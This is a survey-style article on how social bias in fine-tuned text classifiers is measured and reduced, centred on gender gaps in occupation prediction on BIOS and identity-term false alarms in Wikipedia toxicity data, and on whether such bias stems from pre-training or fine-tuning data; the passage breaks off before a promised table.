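# Methods for removing social bias from fine-tuned language models

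## Fine-tuned classifiers and the two biases most studied

A text classifier assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, nurse or surgeon. Since about 2018, people have usually made one by training an existing language model a little further on labelled examples. The resulting classifier can be accurate overall and still make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. It may fail to recognise that a woman is a surgeon, or label a harmless comment as toxic because it contains the word "gay". Researchers call such differences social bias. They have tried to remove it by deleting the words that name a group, masking other words that reveal the group, switching off parts of the network during training, and altering the numbers the model uses to represent a text. Most of the controlled comparisons between these methods date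 from 2020 to 2022, and many use the same two collections of English text: online biographies and comments by Wikipedia editors.

### From language model to classifier

Much of this research uses BERT, a language model from Google, or a closely related model. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model processes unlabelled text, about 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaces most of them with a mask token, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts the originals from the words on either side. BERT is also trained to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source. Nobody has to label the text by hand for either task, so the model can be trained on a large amount of it.

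The second stage is fine-tuning, further training on labelled examples of one task. Every input begins with a special marker. The text passes through the network's layers (12 in the smaller BERT), and the output vector at the marker's position, a list of 768 numbers, serves as a summary of the whole text. This vector is called the representation, *C*. Engineers add one new layer with a weight matrix *W*, which has a row of 768 weights for each possible label. Multiplying the representation by each row gives one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, written softmax(*CW*ᵀ). The classifier outputs the most probable label.

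For a task with 28 labels, the new layer has 28 × 768 = 21,504 weights, while the pre-trained model has 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them, and each labelled example pushes the whole network towards giving the correct label a higher probability. Devlin and colleagues put the time for any of their tasks at a few hours on a single graphics processor. A small team with a few thousand labelled texts can therefore build a classifier on top of a model that it could never have trained itself, and the classifier inherits whatever that model learned during pre-training.

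### Missed surgeons

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the collection of biographies usually known as BIOS in *Bias in Bios*. They searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They found 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from professor (118,400) down to rapper (1,406). The researchers take the occupation label from the first sentence of each biography, then remove that sentence so that the classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest. In their invented example, the first sentence says that Nancy Lee "is a registered nurse". The classifier sees only the text after it, which mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The researchers take gender from the pronouns, which are either he/him or she/her in each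 biography.

The researchers chose the task because recruiters already search the web for candidates and have to determine each person's occupation. For each occupation, they measured the TPR gap, which is the difference between the shares of women and men whom the classifier labelled correctly. Their simplest classifier, which uses only which words occur in a biography, correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those classified correctly. A recruiter who relied on this classifier would start with a list that had a higher proportion of men than the candidate pool.

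Surgery fit a pattern across the 28 occupations. The fewer women an occupation had, the worse the classifier did on women relative to men, and in occupations where women were the majority, it did worse on men. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried three kinds of classifier, and for each one the correlation between the gap and the share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86. They also simulated repeated rounds of classification, in which the people correctly recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, and found that the minority shrank with each round.

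Part of this came directly from the gendered words. When the researchers removed first names and swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", changing nothing else, the simplest classifier changed its answer for 5.5% of the biographies. A classifier that averages word vectors changed its answer for 12.2%. Some of these changes are hard to defend on any view of the task. Among the female rappers whom the simplest classifier recognised only after the swap, 14.7% had previously been labelled as models. Deleting the gendered words altogether narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

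None of these classifiers was a fine-tuned language model, but using a better model did not remove the bias. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on biographies with the pronouns removed. The classifier was right 86.3% of the time, but it was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used he/him as one whose biography had used she/her. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, used BERT and found gender gaps of about 36 percentage points for the occupation of model and 21 for pastor, also with an overall accuracy of 86%.

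### Harmless comments flagged as toxic

The other collection, WIKI, consists of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used it to train a classifier to detect toxic comments, meaning "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comments likely to make people leave a discussion. Human raters labeled the comments. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

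To find out why, Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms, words that name or mark a social group, and counted how often each occurred. "Gay" appeared in 0.5% of all comments but in 3% of the toxic ones. The skew varied a good deal from term to term:

| Identity term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
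| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% |

In Dixon and colleagues' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same proportion holds across the whole dataset, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005), against about 9% of those containing "atheist". A classifier trained on such data can make fewer errors overall by treating the word "gay" alone as evidence of abuse. Only harmless comments containing the word could correct this, and the data contain few of them.

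Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data and retraining the classifier. They chose the passages so that comments with the most skewed terms were toxic no more often than comments in general. On artificial test sentences, the differences in false alarm rates between terms fell by more than a quarter. When they instead added the same number of randomly chosen passages, the differences grew slightly. The skew therefore caused some of the bias, but apparently not all of it, since most of the differences remained.

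Their classifier was a convolutional network, an older design without pre-training, but fine-tuned models show the same pattern. Steed and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier labelled 94.3% of the WIKI comments correctly, yet it still flagged unusually many harmless comments containing "gay" or "homosexual".

### What "social bias" means here

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the papers used "bias" for quite different behaviours, often without explaining who is harmed and why. "Racial bias" could mean that a model encodes African American names close to unpleasant words, or that a toxicity detector gives higher scores to tweets in African American English. A method that removes one of these biases may have no effect on the other.

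For a classifier, social bias is a statistical difference in errors between social groups. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines the corresponding ideal, group fairness, as near-equality between groups on a chosen measure. On BIOS, the usual measure is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. On WIKI, it is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags. Choosing a measure means judging which mistakes matter, and near-equality between two broad groups can hide large differences within them, such as between white women and Black women.

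Bias in a classifier, which generates no text, is a separate problem from offensive output such as a chatbot's insults against Muslims. The two are easy to confuse in the case of WIKI because the task is about toxicity, but the bias there consists of wrongly flagging other people's writing as toxic.

A language model can contain stereotyped associations before it is given any task. Researchers measure them by checking, for example, whether a pre-trained model gives "she" or "he" the higher probability before "is a nurse". These associations are called upstream or intrinsic bias, while differences in the errors of the fine-tuned classifier are called downstream or extrinsic bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) studied the gender that a language model gives to characters in the stories it generates. Before any fine-tuning, the model made the characters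 female more often than US labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of 84 occupations. This slant is measurable even though no single story about a female mechanic is wrong, whereas each biography in BIOS has a correct answer against which the classifier can be checked.

### Who bears the mistakes

On BIOS, the person at risk is the candidate whom a recruiter never sees. Blodgett and colleagues call this an allocational harm, one in which a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly. The harm is hypothetical here, because these studies measure a gap in labels and nobody in them was turned down for a job. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed from across the field, 30 gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique to measure or reduce them.

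On WIKI, the harm is closer to actual use. The research project behind the comments also contributed to Perspective, a public service that scores text for toxicity. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) noted that the *New York Times* was already using Perspective to moderate its readers' comments. False alarms silence people who mention a group, and these people are very often members of it. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that Perspective was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

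The harm from a false alarm depends on how the website uses the score. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site that deletes every comment scoring above some threshold, which makes it hard to discuss anything involving the word "gay". If moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" appear sooner than others, and the same classifier puts everyone else at a disadvantage. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", a property of its use. The methods for removing bias work only on the model.

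### Limits of the two datasets

Both collections are in English, and BIOS includes only two sets of pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a binary model of gender erases people who do not fit it, and they could not be sure that people had written their own biographies. Later work has kept the binary model. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a release of BIOS with a binary gender label to audit a large language model not fine-tuned for the task, and *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) trains a classifier on ten of the occupations, starting from DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Pronouns and job titles reveal nothing about race or class, so closing the gender gap on BIOS does not show that a method reduces racial or class bias.

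The labels also have weaknesses. Those in BIOS come from a search pattern that can wrongly record what a biography says, while those in WIKI are opinions. Binns and colleagues report that ten paid online workers rated each WIKI comment. Of the workers, 55.6% were men and 28.6% were women, and the rest gave another answer or none. On average, the women rated comments as slightly less toxic than the men did. Classifiers trained on either sex's ratings caught 46% to 47% of the comments that men considered toxic, but 42% to 43% of those that women did. Goyal and colleagues later had African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters from neither group judge the same comments from a different website. They found that the raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they judged comments about these groups.

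The choice of comments matters too. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected talk-page comments for a sister set of labels on personal attacks, and found attacks in only about 1% of a random sample. To get enough examples, they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and about 17% of those comments contained attacks. The added comments made up about two thirds of the set and contained nearly all of its attacks, so the link between a word and abuse in that set largely reflects how blocked users write.

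These weaknesses affect the measurement of bias as well as the training. A false positive on WIKI is a flagged comment that the raters considered harmless. If the raters mistook a harmless remark about gay people for an insult, a classifier that makes the same mistake is counted as correct, and the false positive rate does not include the error.

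## How the bias is measured

Comparing a classifier's errors between groups produces 28 gaps for the occupations in BIOS and about 50 false positive rates for the identity terms in WIKI. Researchers condense these into a few summary figures. The choice of figure matters because a change to the classifier can improve one substantially and leave another unchanged.

### The gap for one occupation

The true positive rate (TPR) for women surgeons is P(Ŷ = surgeon | G = woman, Y = surgeon), where Y is the person's real occupation, Ŷ the predicted one and G the gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues subtract the men's rate from the women's, so their simplest classifier had a gap of 0.545 − 0.71 = −0.165 for surgeons. Papers that subtract in the other order get the opposite sign.

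Steed and colleagues divide the two rates instead of subtracting them, which would give 0.77 for these surgeons. Ratios and differences can rank occupations differently by bias. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of male and 80% of female dentists, but 20% of male and 10% of female DJs. The gap is ten percentage points for both occupations, but a female DJ is half as likely as a male DJ to get the right label.

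The gap also determines how the classifier changes the make-up of a candidate pool. Women's share of the correctly recognised surgeons equals their share of all surgeons, multiplied by the women's TPR and divided by the overall TPR. With the simplest classifier, their share therefore falls from 14.6% to 11.6% (0.146 × 0.545 ÷ 0.686). De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that whenever a gender is in the minority in an occupation and has the lower TPR, its share of the people correctly recognised is smaller than its share of the occupation.

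### Summaries across occupations

A plain average of the gaps is a poor summary because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if three occupations have gaps of −0.20, +0.10 and +0.02, the mean is about −0.03. This makes the classifier look almost fair, although it misses women far more often than men in one occupation and men more often than women in another.

The usual remedy is the root mean square, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, calculate over all the occupations in BIOS:

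RMS = √[(gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gapₙ²) ÷ *n*]

For the three occupations, the squared gaps are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0004. Their mean is 0.0168, and its square root is about 0.13. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight and removes the signs, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, but their direction is lost. Three gaps of −0.13, all against women, would also give 0.13. Every occupation counts equally, however few biographies it has, so a noisy estimate for a small occupation can change the result.

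Because the root mean square does not show whether the errors follow stereotypes, researchers also calculate the correlation between the gap in each occupation and the share of women in it. The correlation is near +1 when each gender fares relatively worst in the occupations where it is least common. If women make up 15%, 90% and 50% of the three occupations above, the correlation is about 0.95.

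The correlation, however, does not measure the size of the gaps. If every gap shrank to a tenth of its size (−0.02, +0.01 and +0.002), the root mean square would fall to 0.013, but the correlation would still be 0.95. Making the classifier ten points worse for women in every occupation would not change the correlation either. The gaps can therefore be trivial when the correlation is high, or large when it is low if they do not follow the gender balance, so papers on BIOS usually report both the root mean square and the correlation.

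Typical values for BERT are a root mean square gap between 0.14 and 0.19 and a correlation between 0.8 and 0.9. Ravfogel and colleagues measured 0.184 and 0.883 for a classifier on top of a BERT model they had not fine-tuned, using biographies that still contained names and pronouns. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on biographies without names and pronouns and measured 0.145 and 0.818. The training and the text both differed, so the comparison does not show which made the gaps smaller.

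### Equal opportunity and statistical parity

The TPR gap is closely related to a fairness criterion called equal opportunity, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A classifier satisfies equal opportunity if people who truly belong to a class are equally likely to be recognised as members, whatever their group. On BIOS, this means a TPR gap of zero in every occupation. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates, so male and female non-surgeons must be equally likely to be mistaken for surgeons.

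Statistical parity, also called independence or demographic parity, requires the classifier to give each label to the same share of women as of men, regardless of the true labels. If it labels 3% of the men as surgeons, it must also label 3% of the women as surgeons. A perfectly accurate classifier satisfies equal opportunity but violates statistical parity when men and women differ in their occupations, as they do throughout BIOS.

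The distinction between parity and equal opportunity matters for methods that hide gender from the classifier, because hiding gender pushes predictions towards parity. Ravfogel and colleagues, who propose such a method, acknowledge that being oblivious to gender is not in general the same as equal opportunity, but they find that the two tend to occur together in practice.

### False positive rates for identity terms

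On WIKI, researchers calculate a false positive rate for each identity term, which is the share of harmless comments containing that term that the model wrongly flags as harmful. Equal rates across terms are also a form of equal opportunity, with "harmless" as the class, because harmless comments then have the same chance of passing whichever term they contain.

Steed and colleagues divide each term's false positive rate by the overall rate, so a value of 1 means that the classifier flags harmless comments with the term as toxic just as often as harmless comments in general. Anyone repeating their work should follow the verbal definition, because the printed formula has the labels reversed and gives the share of *toxic* comments that the classifier misses.

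Panda and colleagues summarise the rates by their mean and standard deviation across terms, and call the standard deviation the spread. Both are necessary. A classifier that flagged half of all harmless comments, whatever terms they contained, would have a spread of zero. The mean can look tolerable even when the classifier flags every harmless comment that mentions a few of the groups. Panda and colleagues' BERT had a mean rate of 7.31% on one test set with 50 terms, but it flagged practically every harmless sentence with "gay" or "homosexual". These two terms account for 4 of the 7.31 points.

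Neither summary includes toxic comments that the classifier fails to flag. A classifier that never flagged anything would get a perfect score of zero on both but leave members of the same groups exposed to abuse, so readers need to consider accuracy alongside these rates.

### Template sentences and real comments

That test set, known as "madlibs", consists of 89,000 artificial sentences. Dixon and colleagues wrote templates, some toxic and some harmless, with a blank for the identity term, and a program filled in each blank with every term on the list. All terms therefore occur equally often, in the same sentences, and any difference between their false positive rates must come from the term itself. The alternative is to use real WIKI comments held out from training, about 32,000 of them. Panda and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned BERT on both:

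| | Madlibs | Held-out comments |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95.88% | 98.43% |
| Mean FPR across terms | 7.31% | 3.55% |
| Spread of FPR across terms | 23.89 points | 4.33 points |
| FPR for "homosexual" | about 100% | 8.2% |

A reader who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the classifier had a modest problem.

Much of the difference probably comes from text length. Many madlibs sentences contain little more than an identity term and an adjective, so the term strongly affects the score. Steed and colleagues found that their RoBERTa classifier labelled the word "gay" as toxic even when it was the entire input. In a real comment, dozens of other words about sources and article titles can outweigh the term.

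The number of examples matters too. Madlibs has nearly 1,800 sentences for each term. If "homosexual" is as common in the held-out comments as Dixon and colleagues found in WIKI as a whole, only about 64 of them contain it, and roughly 40 of those are harmless. A rate of 8.2% would then mean about three flagged comments. Panda and colleagues left out every term with fewer than ten held-out comments, so the two means in the table cover different sets of terms.

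Madlibs is the better test of whether a classifier treats a word as evidence of abuse. The held-out comments give a better idea of how often this would affect people writing on Wikipedia, at least for the common terms. They are less useful for estimating the effect on a site where people post one-line replies, which look more like the Madlibs templates.

### Measures that do not depend on a threshold

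Toxicity classifiers usually give each comment a score between 0 and 1, and the website chooses the threshold above which it acts. False positive rates depend on that threshold, so moving it can change which of two classifiers appears less biased. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed measures based on how a classifier ranks comments.

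Their starting point is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5. Borkan and colleagues divide the test data into comments that mention a group and all other comments, the background, and calculate three versions:

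- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell abuse from ordinary talk about the group.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic background comments with harmless comments about the group. A low value means that harmless mentions outrank real abuse, which leads to false positives.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless background comments with toxic comments about the group. A low value means that the classifier is likely to miss abuse that mentions the group.

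A classifier may also shift the scores of comments about a group without ranking any harmless comment above a toxic one. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap. For harmless comments, it is 0.5 minus the probability that a background comment scores higher than one about the group. The gap runs from −0.5 to +0.5. Zero means no consistent shift, and a positive value means that comments about the group get higher toxicity scores. They calculate a second gap in the same way for toxic comments.

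They applied these measures to the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, using a set of template sentences like madlibs:

| Term | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Average equality gap, harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | +0.48 |
| queer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.28 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | −0.26 |

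Among sentences containing "homosexual", the model almost always gave toxic ones a higher toxicity score than harmless ones. But more than half the time, a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. The model could evidently recognise abuse, but it also scored sentences much higher for containing the word, so no single threshold can work well for sentences with and without it. The word "queer" also raised scores, but too little to put many sentences in the wrong order.

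Borkan and colleagues then tested the model on real comments from online forums. They asked raters which groups each comment referred to, so a comment about "same-sex marriage" counted even if it contained none of the listed terms. The real comments revealed more bias than the templates, the reverse of Panda and colleagues' result. The measures may explain the conflict. A BPSN AUC depends on how harmless comments rank against toxic ones, and the toxic templates are so blatant that a harmless sentence needs a very large penalty to outrank them. Real toxic comments are often milder, so a smaller penalty is enough. Text length also mattered in this study, and comments under 100 characters showed more bias than the whole collection.

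The AUC measures describe the scores, but a website still has to pick a threshold for flagging comments. At that threshold, the number of wrongly flagged comments may differ between groups in ways that the AUC does not show.

### Upstream scores and probes

All the measures so far concern downstream bias, the errors of the finished classifier. Many papers instead report a score for the language model itself, and some report how well a probe can recover gender from its representations. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

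The most common upstream score is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on a psychological test of people's implicit associations. It measures how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For a word such as "salary", it takes the average closeness to a list of male words and subtracts the average closeness to a list of female words. WEAT averages this difference over a set of career words and over a set of family words, then reports the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. Values above 0.8 count as large.

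For models such as RoBERTa, Steed and colleagues compare the probabilities of "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse", after correcting for each pronoun's probability when the occupation is masked. For identity terms, they have the model complete sentences such as "a gay person is …" and measure how negative the 20 most likely words are.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict gender from a model's representations. If men and women are equally common, 50% accuracy is no better than chance, and 100% means that gender is fully recoverable. Gender information that a probe can recover is called leakage. It need not involve a stereotype, since the representation of a biography may reveal gender simply because the text contains "she". Leakage also does not prove that the model's last layer uses gender.

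In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) show that probes and association scores can give conflicting results. They applied an erasure method to BERT's vectors for words that are not explicitly gendered but lean towards one gender, such as "captain" and "lipstick". The accuracy of a linear probe fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, no better than guessing, but the WEAT score fell only from 1.17 to 1.13. Words also kept much the same neighbours. The correlation between a word's original gender lean and the share of leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. A linear probe can detect only information that a flat boundary separates, a restriction that the other two measures don't have.

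### Whether the measures move together

If upstream scores predicted downstream bias, developers could check a language model once and skip the separate test for every task. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested for this relationship in hundreds of models. They used static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, and increased or reduced the vectors' bias. They then trained systems using these vectors to detect hate speech in English and Spanish, and to perform coreference resolution in English, which means working out whom a word like "she" refers to. For each version, they compared the vectors' WEAT score with the differences in the system's errors between groups.

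No relationship between WEAT scores and bias in the tasks held across all the experiments. For coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation for one type of word vector and none for the other. For English hate speech, a higher WEAT score went with a larger gap in recall (the true positive rate, or TPR) when the finished vectors had been altered, but with a smaller gap when the text used to train them had been altered. For Spanish, there was no overall positive correlation.

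WEAT and the downstream tests used different words, so they may have measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the downstream tests. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even for coreference, a WEAT score of zero still corresponded to a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a combined measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

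Results for fine-tuned models are similarly mixed. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa many times on BIOS and on a coreference task, altering the training data in several ways meant to reduce bias. They measured how easily a probe could learn gender from the representations, rather than just its final accuracy, because a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising examples. This measure explained 82% of the variation in the summed TPR gaps for coreference (R² = 0.817) and 5% for BIOS.

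They then froze each BIOS model, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer on the original biographies. After this retraining, the probe measure explained 45% of the variation in the TPR gaps. Some alterations, above all balancing the number of men and women in each occupation, had apparently stopped the last layer from using gender information but left that information in the representation, where the new layer could use it again. On this reading, leakage indicates how biased a model could become if somebody reused it, but is a poor guide to how biased it is now. The link with the FPR gaps, however, became weaker after the retraining.

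Even the stronger results depend on the choice of data. Orgad and colleagues ran their probes on the same texts that they used to measure the errors. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) ran similar correlation tests but took the internal measure from a different dataset, the relationship almost disappeared (*r*² = 0.025). This is a serious problem for general-purpose upstream scores, which appeal mainly because they can be used without knowing the task in advance. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews the evidence and also notes that upstream tests can give conflicting results, and that a lower score can come with changes in the model's general ability to predict text.

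Some studies report solid correlations, but they compare occupations within one model instead of comparing models. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) examined 54 occupations in a small language model of an older type, trained on Wikipedia. At the end of training, the gender lean of an occupation's word vector correlated at about 0.6 with its lean in a sentence similarity test. But from halfway through the first of 40 passes over the training text, changes in one measure no longer tracked changes in the other. An upstream score may therefore help to guess which occupations a model will treat unequally, but it does not show that a model with a lower score will treat them better.

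Steed and colleagues found the same kind of correlation in RoBERTa, 0.43 across the occupations in BIOS and 0.59 across the identity terms in WIKI. They attribute most of it to the fine-tuning data, which contain many of the same stereotypes as the pre-training text.

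## Whether the bias comes from pre-training or from the fine-tuning data

A classifier could learn to associate surgeons with men from the text used in pre-training or from the labelled examples used in fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues call the idea that the bias comes from pre-training the bias transfer hypothesis. In its strong form, stereotypes in the pre-trained model persist through fine-tuning and affect the classifier's errors, so a more biased pre-trained model should produce a more biased classifier. In its weaker form, the pre-trained model determines most of the harm, but other sources can contribute.

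Who can remove the bias depends on where it comes from. If it comes from pre-training, the few organisations that pre-train language models could remove it once, and every classifier built on their models would benefit. If it comes from the fine-tuning data, a "debiased" language model would falsely reassure teams, who would each still have to examine their own labelled data and their classifier's errors. A correlation between bias scores for the pre-trained model and the fine-tuned classifier cannot identify the source, because the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data share many stereotypes. A better test is to change the pre-trained model, fine-tune it as usual and see whether the classifier's errors change.

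### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues ran this test on the 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, using BIOS (without pronouns) and WIKI. They altered the model in three ways. The first was to skip pre-training and fine-tune from random weights. The second was to add random noise to the embedding matrix, the table that gives each token its initial vector. The third, used only for BIOS, was to apply SentDebias, a debiasing method from 2020.

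SentDebias uses principal component analysis to find a few directions *v*₁ … *v*ₖ in the model's vector space that capture gender. It then subtracts from each vector *h* the part that lies along those directions:

*ĥ* = *h* − γ Σⱼ ⟨*h*, *v*ⱼ⟩ *v*ⱼ

The standard method sets γ to 1, which removes the gender component exactly. Steed and colleagues varied γ from −50 to 50. Negative values amplify the component, and a value of 50 reverses it and makes it 49 times as large.

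The table shows how closely each altered model's biases correlated with those of the original RoBERTa, across the 28 occupations in BIOS or the 50 identity terms in WIKI.

| Change to RoBERTa | BIOS, upstream | BIOS, downstream | WIKI, upstream | WIKI, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
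| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |

The top row, for a network that started with random weights, is the most informative. Such a network has no stereotypes before fine-tuning, and its upstream scores were unrelated to RoBERTa's. After fine-tuning on BIOS, it favoured men and women in nearly the same occupations as the pre-trained model did, a pattern it can only have learned from the biographies. It was also a usable classifier, with 80.4% accuracy against the pre-trained model's 86.3%.

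A high correlation shows that the pattern of gaps survived, but the gaps could still have shrunk. SentDebias reduced upstream bias as intended but did not shrink them. At every debiasing strength, the classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

The results for WIKI are less clear. Adding noise or skipping pre-training moved the median bias slightly towards zero, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and in some cases grew. The model without pre-training is also a poor basis for comparison because its accuracy was 67.4%, while labelling every comment harmless would give an accuracy of about 90%.

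Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the experiment with BERT and 25 identity terms. They too found that skipping pre-training or adding noise left downstream bias mostly unchanged. Their paper is inconsistent about the fine-tuning data. According to the abstract, slight changes to how often words occur together significantly affect bias, but in the experiments, balancing the numbers of men and women made almost no difference.

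### What predicts the remaining bias

To compare the two possible sources directly, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression to the results for BIOS:

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of she/her biographies + adjustments

The TPR ratio is the women's true positive rate divided by the men's. Upstream bias is the difference in log probability between "she" and "he" in the pronoun test. The share of she/her biographies in the fine-tuning data is a proxy for any bias in those data. The adjustments account for differences between sentence templates and between model versions.

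Across all the pre-trained versions, β₂, the coefficient for the share of she/her biographies, was 0.633. An occupation with ten percentage points more she/her biographies had a TPR ratio about 6.5% higher, for example 0.82 instead of 0.77. The coefficient for upstream bias was −0.018. SentDebias narrowed the log-probability gap for nurses by 0.3, and a reduction of that size was associated with a TPR ratio only 0.5% higher. This effect is tiny and in the opposite direction to the one the hypothesis predicts.

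Upstream and downstream bias are correlated, apparently because both follow the gender balance of the occupations. In the regression on the unmodified RoBERTa, with each template's score entered separately, upstream bias explained 3% of the variation in the TPR ratios and had a positive coefficient. Adding the share of she/her biographies raised the explained variation to 50% and turned the upstream coefficient negative. Fine-tuning also seems to rewrite the model's associations. When Steed and colleagues repeated the pronoun test after fine-tuning, the gender balance in BIOS predicted the new scores, but the original upstream scores did not.

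On WIKI, upstream bias matters more. It is measured there by the negativity of the model's sentence completions, and bias in the fine-tuning data by the proportion of a term's mentions that are toxic. An increase of 0.1 in negativity, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate. An increase of ten percentage points in toxic mentions was associated with a 6.3% higher rate.

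These figures pool the altered and unaltered models. For the unmodified RoBERTa alone, the two coefficients were nearly equal (0.59 for negativity and 0.65 for toxic mentions), and the negativity coefficient barely changed when the researchers added the information about the fine-tuning data. A shared dependence on the same stereotypes, which explains the link on BIOS, therefore accounts for little of the link on WIKI. Pre-training seems to contribute separately there, which fits the finding that deleting identity terms from the fine-tuning data reduced bias only in models without pre-training.

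Steed and colleagues treat the observations in their regression as independent, but the five templates for each occupation share one TPR ratio. The 140 observations for the unmodified model therefore contain only 28 distinct outcomes, and the coefficients are probably less certain than the paper suggests. Also, changing a variable that strongly predicts bias does not necessarily reduce the bias. Equalising the numbers of men and women in each occupation hardly changed RoBERTa's gaps, presumably because the biographies still described men and women differently.

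Steed and colleagues list further limits. Their results may not extend to other languages, to tasks other than classification, or to bias against African American English. Their upstream tests may miss the associations that matter, although they chose tests that track real employment statistics. Prejudiced labels may distort the downstream measures. Reducing upstream bias often made the model less accurate, so the effect of the bias is harder to isolate.

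### Debiasing during an earlier round of fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reported a more hopeful result for upstream debiasing in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while applying a debiasing method, discarded the last layer, and fine-tuned the rest on a second task or dataset without debiasing. If the benefit lasted, a single team could debias a model and share it.

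The method for hate speech was explanation regularisation. It measures the importance φ(*w*, *x*) of an identity term *w* in a text *x* by how much the prediction changes when the term is removed. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus α Σ φ(*w*, *x*)², which penalises the model for relying on such terms. The method for gender was adversarial training, in which a second classifier is trained to predict gender from the representation while the main network is trained to prevent it.

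The relevant baseline is a model that went through the same two rounds of fine-tuning without debiasing, since an extra round can itself change the bias. In the table below, lower numbers are better. For the datasets from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, each figure is the sum of how far the false positive rates for 25 identity terms differ from the overall rate on template sentences. The BIOS figures are average gaps in true positive rate, in percentage points. The coreference resolution figures are differences in F1 between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them.

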